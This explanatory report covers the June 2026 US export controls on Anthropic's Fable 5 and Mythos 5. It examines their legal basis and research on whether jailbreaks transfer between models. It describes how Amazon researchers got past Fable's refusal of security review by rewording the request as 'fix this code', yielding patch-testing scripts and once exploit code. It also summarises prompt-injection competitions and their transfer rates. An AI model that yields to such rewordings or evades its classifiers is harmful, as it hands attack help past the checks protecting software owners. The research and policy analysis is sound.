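# Do export controls on access to AI models work when the models share the same weaknesses?

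## What happened in June 2026, and what does it put in question?

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before a listed technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments have long controlled weapons this way, and in the 1990s the United States did the same with strong encryption. In June 2026 it applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the San Francisco company Anthropic. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. The Commerce Department acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that many other models, including a Chinese one, would do the same work for anyone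 who asked.

If that reply is right, it is hard to see what shutting off one model achieved, though the control may have had some benefit if the reply is only partly right. How far it is right depends largely on what "the same" means.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the part covering these measures authorises a mandatory licence for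 releasing a model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had secured the voluntary approach because he thought licensing would let the biggest labs capture their regulators, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Sacks was defending a licence requirement eleven days after Trump signed the order.

Anthropic released both models on June 9, when the agencies had barely started on their 60 days. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners doing defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Both are hosted models, which run on the provider's servers and receive customers' requests over the internet. Customers never receive the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model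 and would let anyone with enough computing power run it. This is why Anthropic could later switch both models off in an evening, which would have been impossible if the weights had already been on the internet for anyone to download.

Safety classifiers are the main barrier between Fable users and Mythos-level hacking help. These smaller AI systems watch a model's inputs and outputs and block the risky ones. According to Anthropic's launch post, when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic had tuned them to catch some harmless requests too. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past safeguards like these, and the worst sort, a universal jailbreak, works for many different forbidden requests. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking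 for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress in a short trial. Anthropic warned at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely.

By Thursday, June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a smaller gap in Fable 5's safeguards. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to read Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers took open-source code with publicly recorded flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. When they instead asked the models to "fix this code", they got usable output, which they turned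 in several manual steps into scripts for testing the patches.

Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could in principle use the same route to look for targets. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from Moussouris's description.

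Amazon first told Anthropic about the Fable jailbreak. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government then learned of it almost by accident, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. At least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, Digital Today reported, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

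Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ slightly. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down over a "national security threat", with no further details. The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

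It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a public rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad or move it between foreign countries, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). It also needed one to release either model to a foreign person inside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The law calls such a release a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*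 (2026). Several export-control experts doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export.

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign nationals, so under its terms an American could have kept using Fable 5, including with the jailbreak. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The first progress came on June 26, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce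 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted Lutnick's letter, in which he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government was relying on vetted access, meaning that only users whose identity and purpose someone has checked may use the model. Safeguards inside the model matter less when its users have been vetted.

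On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops ordinary coding requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the restrictions, so the classifier may not have been the reason. Supporters of the June letter can say that it forced a fix within three weeks, while opponents can say that the fix blocked something harmless.

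### Two accounts of one bypass

Sacks laid out the government's case in a post on X, which ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quoted at length. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had come forward with a jailbreak. According to Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or take the model down, "Dario refused", and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks also asked how Anthropic could call a jailbreak of Mythos not serious after promoting the model as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quoted a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

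In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Commerce's account to a House committee. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and was instead based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

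Anthropic made its case in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the shutdown. The company called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal", and said it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no leading lab could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

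The two sides' accounts of their conduct conflict less than they seem to. Both agree that officials wanted the model down and that Anthropic left it up. A source close to the company insists that it never refused to fix anything, which may well be true too, since it had only 90 minutes and no details.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about the danger because they were judging different things. Officials were judging the capabilities behind Fable's safeguards. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic was judging what Amazon's prompts actually got the model to produce. Both can be right, because the bypass got past the safeguards of the strongest hacking model in the world but yielded only ordinary results. It is still unclear whether someone could have extended the bypass to get more. Fox Business reported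 that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, but nobody has shown this publicly, and both Moussouris and Anthropic's later tests contradict it. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader and had a great deal of money at stake, but the available evidence favours its description of what the bypass yielded.

The jailbreak cannot explain why Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5. Users of that model needed no jailbreak, because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for them, so the worry must have been about who those users were. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and the NSA was pushing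 for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that the White House never raised this with it. The argument that other models can do the same things answers Amazon's report, but it does not address a government's concern that the wrong people have access to the unprotected version.

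### What it can mean for models to share a weakness

People in this argument use "shared vulnerabilities" to mean at least three things without distinguishing them, though they have different consequences for a control on a single model.

Models can share a jailbreak. If a prompt that gets past Fable's safeguards also gets past those on OpenAI's and Google's models, turning off Fable leaves the jailbreak working on the others. But the harm a jailbreak allows depends on what the model can do. If Fable is far better at hacking than the rest, turning it off still prevents the worst use of the jailbreak. So a shared jailbreak is, on its own, a fairly weak argument against the control, though it is a better argument against blaming one company for carelessness. "Fix this code" is an awkward example of a shared jailbreak, because the models that Anthropic compared with Fable didn't need one.

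Models can also share the ability that a jailbreak unlocks, and this bears most directly on the control. The control's value depends on marginal capability, meaning what a jailbroken model lets someone do beyond what the best freely available alternative already allows. If there is no margin, the control delays an attacker by perhaps an afternoon while they switch to another model. About 100 security professionals argued roughly this in an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". However, models can have this ability to different degrees. Kahn notes that Mythos could find several flaws and chain them together on its own, potentially into a whole attack, and that it was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test ranges. A model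 that can only spot a bug in a file someone gives it does not share that ability, so anyone who says that other models can do the same has to specify which ability they mean.

Several models may also find the same security flaws when given the same piece of ordinary software. This overlap is different from equal ability, since two equally good models can find different flaws. Anthropic mostly tested for overlap when it checked whether other models found the flaws in Amazon's report, and they did. But those flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, so the result is little evidence of whether models would find the same undiscovered flaws.

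Overlap in the bugs that models find matters to defenders as much as to attackers. When every model finds the same bug, a defender with any of them can patch what an attacker with Fable would have used, so taking Fable away does little good or harm. When Fable finds bugs that the others miss, a control keeps those bugs from attackers and from the people who would have fixed them. The open letter's signatories say that the models are nothing unique, and also that it is dangerous to take "the best capabilities" from defenders. These claims are in some tension, though both could be true if Fable is mainly faster or more reliable than its rivals. In that case, attackers lose the same advantage, so the control has at least some effect.

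### Judging a control on one model

It helps to split the question of whether the control works into four narrower ones: who loses access, what they can use instead, how long the loss lasts, and what harm the control does to everyone else.

Lawful users certainly lost access in June 2026: Anthropic's customers at home and abroad, its foreign employees, and the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos to secure their own systems. A British member of parliament said that hospitals in the UK had been using Fable 5. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, and it is unknown whether any attacker lost access. Anthropic's other models and all other developers' models remained available as substitutes throughout. The loss of access lasted 14 days for the organisations on Lutnick's list and 19 days for the general public.

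The four answers can conflict, and the last two can justify a control that looks hopeless on the second. For example, even if rival models will catch up within three months, the control may be worth having if attackers have nothing as good until then and vetted defenders keep their access and spend the time patching. Lutnick's June 26 list came closest to that arrangement. The June 12 letter came closer to the reverse, because it cut defenders off from the model overnight, while anyone who wanted only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable could get it from another model the same evening.

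## Does using a model over the internet count as an export?

Using a model over the internet probably didn't count as an export under the rules as BIS had explained them before June 2026. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the answer travels to Canada but the model stays on its server. Lutnick treated this access as an export anyway in his letter, and no court has decided whether he had the authority to do so. If he did, the Commerce Department can bar foreigners from any American-hosted model by letter. Otherwise, it needs a new law from Congress or a narrower target than the whole model.

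### What the law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute behind US controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations. The Act and the regulations apply to "items", which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines as commodities, software or technology. Technology includes information "in tangible or intangible form" that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A blueprint for a controlled machine is technology, and so is an engineer's spoken explanation of how to build it.

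There are two ways to export an item. One is to send it out of the country "in any manner", which includes transmitting a file. The other, called a deemed export, is to release technology or source code to a foreign person. A foreign person is anyone who isn't a citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees.

Much then depends on what counts as releasing technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access doesn't count, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. So a foreign engineer who walks past a machine hasn't necessarily received its technology, but she has if a colleague gives her the design drawings. The regulations on deemed exports also cover source code, the version of a program that programmers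 write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs.

Commerce has fairly regularly used is-informed letters like Lutnick's to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers, often before it publishes a broader restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told the House committee in July, S&P Global reported, that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. But a letter can only require a licence for exporting something the law already covers, and can't make an activity count as an export if it otherwise wouldn't.

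### Two grounds for a worldwide ban

Lutnick required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He cited two legal provisions but, according to the report, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

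Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Several agencies must first identify such a technology together, in a process that includes public comment. Commerce then controls the technology "identified pursuant to" that process, and may do so through interim measures such as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one person that a licence is required. The text ties these interim controls to technology that the agencies have already identified, so on the natural reading a letter can speed up the control but can't replace the identification. Commerce could answer that interim controls are meant to apply before the slow work is finished. That isn't absurd, since the alternative is to wait months while a dangerous technology spreads.

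On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and notice process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones (whose weights anyone can download), had it too. Congress had already told the agencies to consider similar questions. When they identify a technology to control, they must take into account its development in foreign countries and how effective controls are at limiting its spread. The skipped process included the stage at which someone should have asked whether other models could do the same things. Kessler testified that the letter imposing the controls had no interagency review, so probably nobody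 formally asked.

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The bureau may require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or one of a group of heavily restricted countries that includes Iran and North Korea. Military intelligence here means the intelligence arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A different section covers other government intelligence bodies.

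This ground supports the finding of risk better than it supports such a broad ban. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding a factual basis, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use this ground against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

There is some justification for the section's breadth. A GRU officer can rent a server in Portugal or borrow somebody's account, and the section covers such users wherever they are, whereas a ban on traffic from the listed countries would miss them. However, this is an argument for checking who customers are, and it does little to justify excluding a British hospital whose identity nobody doubts. The section also requires BIS to review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", so on paper that hospital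 would have faced the same presumption as a supplier to the GRU. In practice, Commerce restored trusted organisations' access by exempting them from the licence requirement.

### Weights, running model or answers

Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting an item, so it matters what the item was. Lutnick's letter named the two models as a whole. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government might control. He argues that the weights fit most clearly under export controls, since they are the technology itself. Sending the weights abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense, and giving a foreign employee a copy would probably be a deemed export.

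But a control on the weights wouldn't affect ordinary customers, since they never receive a copy. It would restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company might need some of them to fix the problem the government was worried about. It also wouldn't have stopped Amazon's jailbreak, which worked through the normal interface.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and briefly added model weights to the US control list. Accounts of how the rule ended differ. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office. Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025, citing a BIS press release that announced it. Just Security reports that Commerce said that month it "would rescind" the rule, and Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Most likely, BIS announced the repeal and stopped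 enforcement without completing the formal paperwork. Either way, nobody was enforcing a general control on weights in June 2026. Commerce could still restrict them by letter under section 744.22(b), which can cover any item subject to the regulations, including one that isn't on the list.

Only a control on the running model matches what the letter did. It affects every foreign customer, including one who asks for help with a spreadsheet, and Americans too if the provider can't tell them apart from foreigners. To impose such a control, Commerce has to treat typing a prompt and reading the reply as a release of the model.

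The government could instead control particular answers. Rozenshtein thinks this is at least arguable, because if software for conducting cyberattacks is a controlled item, an answer explaining how to develop it could count as technology, and the provider plainly releases an answer to whoever asked for it. The Law Reform Institute has tested a similar idea on weapons, which come under a separate set of State Department rules. It worked with an expert on those rules to ask models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would likely be controlled in at least one category, without jailbreaks. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, so the result is a proof of concept.

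The institute reports these tests in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* and argues that the company running the model is the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the company wouldn't automatically escape it by showing that a user had tricked the model. This rule would be hard to obey because classifying a piece of technical information can take a specialist hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about.

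Still, a control on answers suits models that share abilities. It applies to any US model that gives the same answer, so there is no reason to single out Fable. It might not have covered much of Amazon's report, though, because the regulations exclude published information and some of the flaws in the report were already public. It's less clear whether that exclusion would cover test scripts that Fable helped to write for one user, because the institute argues that a reply to one person isn't a publication.

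None of this justifies the letter as Lutnick wrote it. Harvard Law Review points out that he mentioned no particular outputs and no controlled items that those outputs would help anyone build. BIS has said that potential access isn't a release, and a user has at most potential access to an answer the model hasn't written yet.

### What BIS had told cloud companies

The main evidence against treating access as an export is an advisory opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) on companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The bureau concluded that the service wasn't subject to the regulations because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It also told the companies that they didn't have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have needed to know on June 12.

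A second opinion, from 2011, covered foreign technicians who maintain a cloud service and may see technology that customers store on it. BIS said that the provider isn't the exporter of that technology and so doesn't make a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter in the ordinary sense. The objection seems correct under the letter of the rule. The opinion doesn't help Anthropic much with its own foreign staff anyway, because the weights they handle belong to the company, not a customer.

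The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) comes closest to the Fable case. It concerned programs that customers use on a server without downloading them. BIS found that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. Fable is used in much the same way, with a prompt as the data. BIS applied the same reasoning to foreign government users of certain encryption software that would otherwise have needed a licence. Citing the opinion, DeButts (2014) told software vendors that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud doesn't export it to them.

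The opinions only give advice about particular facts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations. Commerce could also rely on the 2014 opinion's statement that there "may be export of technology in this context". Unlike an online spreadsheet, which rearranges the user's own figures, a model can return information the user never knew, such as how to attack a particular program. So the opinions are strong evidence that using the running model isn't an export of the model, but much weaker evidence about whether its output is an export. All three opinions were still on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page in August 2026, two months after the letter.

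Congress also seems to have thought that the law was missing something. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025, the announcement from McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), explained that the 2018 Act doesn't explicitly address remote access. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, *Remote Access Security Act*, would add remote access to the activities the government can control. It covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. What Lutnick did five months after the House passed the bill closely fits this description.

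The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* entry showed no further action as of June. Lutnick therefore acted without the power that the bill would have given him. (A separate rule in November 2026 addressed remote access to chips, as opposed to models.) Judges are usually wary of reading much into a bill that hasn't passed, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that already exists. Here, though, the bill's sponsors and BIS's published opinions both suggest that the power didn't already exist.

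### What Commerce could say in its defence

Lutnick's letter contained no legal argument, so the case for it is partly guesswork. The best textual argument is that Congress defined "export" and "technology" broadly. The definitions list what each term "includes", which leaves room for things not on the list, and technology can be intangible information. If Mythos can find flaws and turn them into working attacks, one could argue that it holds the information an adversary needs and that renting it out hands over the useful part.

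This argument is missing a step. Under the Act, technology must be necessary ("required," in the regulations) for developing, producing or using some item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified the item. The models' offensive abilities are good evidence that foreign access could be dangerous, but they don't show that access is an export, because the Act doesn't cover everything dangerous.

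Commerce has a better argument based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way. If enough queries can produce something close to a copy, access starts to resemble a slow release of the model. Harvard Law Review answers with the rule on object code. The regulations don't treat giving a foreign person in the United States a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can often, with a lot of effort, work backwards from it to something like its source code. It would be odd to treat an ordinary customer's question more strictly than a compiled program because a different customer might send millions of questions.

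Commerce could also have acted without calling access an export, because some of its rules restrict what Americans do for certain foreign users, including providing services. Under the 2009 opinion, a cloud company could need a licence even for a service outside the regulations if it knew that the service would directly assist a missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the controls on Americans' activities to military intelligence. Such a rule could support an order to keep the GRU off Fable, but it offers no obvious basis for a ban on everyone else.

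### Speech and the lawsuit

Even a clear statutory power would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's ability to license speech. Judges treated encryption source code as speech in the Bernstein case of the 1990s, but it is less clear that model weights are speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody writes weights by hand, and a person who opens the file learns almost nothing from it. But a developer who publishes weights is sharing research results with others who want to study and build on them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. When US courts allow the licensing of speech, they generally want clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, while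 Lutnick's requirement applied "until further notice".

With a hosted model, the stronger speech claim concerns the answers, since these are text that people read. This claim also has a statutory version, based on the Berman Amendment, which prevents the President from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials" such as books and films, with some exceptions. The same limit applies to the first of Lutnick's two grounds, because section 4817 forbids Commerce to control, under that subsection, any technology that the emergency-powers law exempts. Harvard Law Review is therefore too broad when it describes this limit as one that the export regulations lack. Nobody has tested whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

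Legion LegalTech's lawsuit nearly tested this question in court. The company makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, and it had built Fable 5 into its products. Its developers working from Canada lost access when the controls took effect, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. It was a good test case because Canadian developers of legal software have little in common with foreign users such as Russian military intelligence.

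Commerce withdrew the controls a week later and Legion dropped the suit. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no judge answered. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. To find out whether such a letter is legal, a developer that doubts it would have to defy it and risk criminal penalties, or take its model offline and sue.

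## Do the same jailbreaks work on different models?

Many jailbreaks work on more than one model, but they carry over much better from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. In the best recent test, attacks that beat the most robust model also worked fairly often on all the others, while attacks that beat the weakest models almost never worked on the most robust one. So a jailbreak that beats Fable 5 would probably work on at least one other model, most likely one with weaker defences.

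### Universal and transferable jailbreaks

In the June argument, people confused universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests on one model, with transferable jailbreaks, which work on several models. When Anthropic called Amazon's bypass "non-universal", it was describing how much the bypass unlocked in Fable 5, not whether it would have worked on a rival's model.

Whether a jailbreak transfers to other models matters more for a control on a single model. Once Fable 5 is turned off, a jailbreak for it is useful only if it also works on another model, however much it unlocked in Fable 5.

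A universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful request to one model, can still fail on another model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Testers broke the first in 10 minutes with a universal jailbreak that was already public. The second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak, which suggests that the public one didn't work on it.

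*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the other combinations. It analyses a public competition in prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. Contestants found 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5. Each was aimed at a single scenario, but they worked in 44% to 81% of tries on other models from Anthropic and other companies, so they were transferable without being universal. Another group of 63 nearly identical attacks had both properties, working in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But 95 attacks on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed on every closed model.

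### Why models share weaknesses

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples, not by writing an exact rule for what is forbidden, so the model learns only an approximate boundary between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that better data can sharpen this boundary but no model gets it right everywhere. The same is true of the classifiers around the model. Anthropic therefore tuned Fable 5's classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, as a margin, so that a request that slipped past would probably be harmless. Anthropic thinks all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June fell inside this margin, or at worst among ambiguous requests.

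An inexact boundary explains why every model has gaps, but not why different models have the same ones. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is something the major models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions.

There is some direct evidence that the same jailbreaks tend to work on similar models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and compared every pair. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented text in similar ways internally. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, although it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. The researchers measured similarity on harmless prompts, so it didn't just reflect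 two models having learned to refuse the same things.

Similar training data explains less of this than one might expect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models that other researchers had trained on 25 different datasets and gave them all the same safety training. They measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts got past each of the 150 resulting models. Two models that shared their initial training run had almost identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for models trained on different data.

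Chance differences between training runs change which jailbreaks work, even when the developer keeps everything else the same. The best of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the best against a model from a new run in only 27% of pairs. But an attacker who switched models would lose less than this suggests. The 10% of prompts that worked best against one model worked about 92% as often against a model trained on different data.

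These models were tiny by current standards and had the same design, the same safety training and no classifiers. Commercial models from rival companies don't share the same safety training, so the jailbreaks that work on them probably overlap less.

### How often attacks carry over

Jailbreaks developed on one model very often worked on others in the early days of chatbots. In 2023, jailbreaks developed on two small open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 1 more than 45% of the time, and on GPT-3.5 more than 85% of the time, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). Developers have since added much stronger defences, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

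The first very large test came in March and April 2025, when the security company Gray Swan AI ran a competition with AISI's backing. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, either by chatting with them directly or by prompt injection, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, and attacks that beat robust models worked on more models than other attacks did.

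Gray Swan's next big competition, the one with the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, produced clearer figures. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those 13 models and two more. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen. On the newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, so a developer can fix many of these weaknesses in one generation.

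The direction of transfer made a big difference. None of the attacks taken from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Attacks taken from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. The researchers argue that an attack has to exploit something fairly basic to get past strong safety training, and that weaker models have the same basic flaw.

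These transfer rates come from only 44 attacks, and they may be inflated because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. But attacks sometimes failed even when the researchers reran them on the original model, so a failure on a new model doesn't always mean that the new model is immune.

The 2026 competition is also limited because it tested only prompt injection. Someone asking Fable 5 for hacking help has to get past classifiers that look for such requests, whereas the competition mostly tested whether a model would follow instructions from a third party. I therefore expect jailbreaks to transfer less between well-guarded commercial services than these figures show.

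More recent tests still find large differences between models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of prompt-injection tests from October, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but 8.4% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

### How companies' own safeguards limit transfer

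A jailbreak that works on a model can still fail if a separate classifier blocks the reply. Each company builds its own classifiers, so a prompt that gets past OpenAI's may fail against Anthropic's even if the models share a weakness. Companies also look for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. This makes trial and error harder, particularly for someone who has to adapt a jailbreak to several services and risks losing an account on each.

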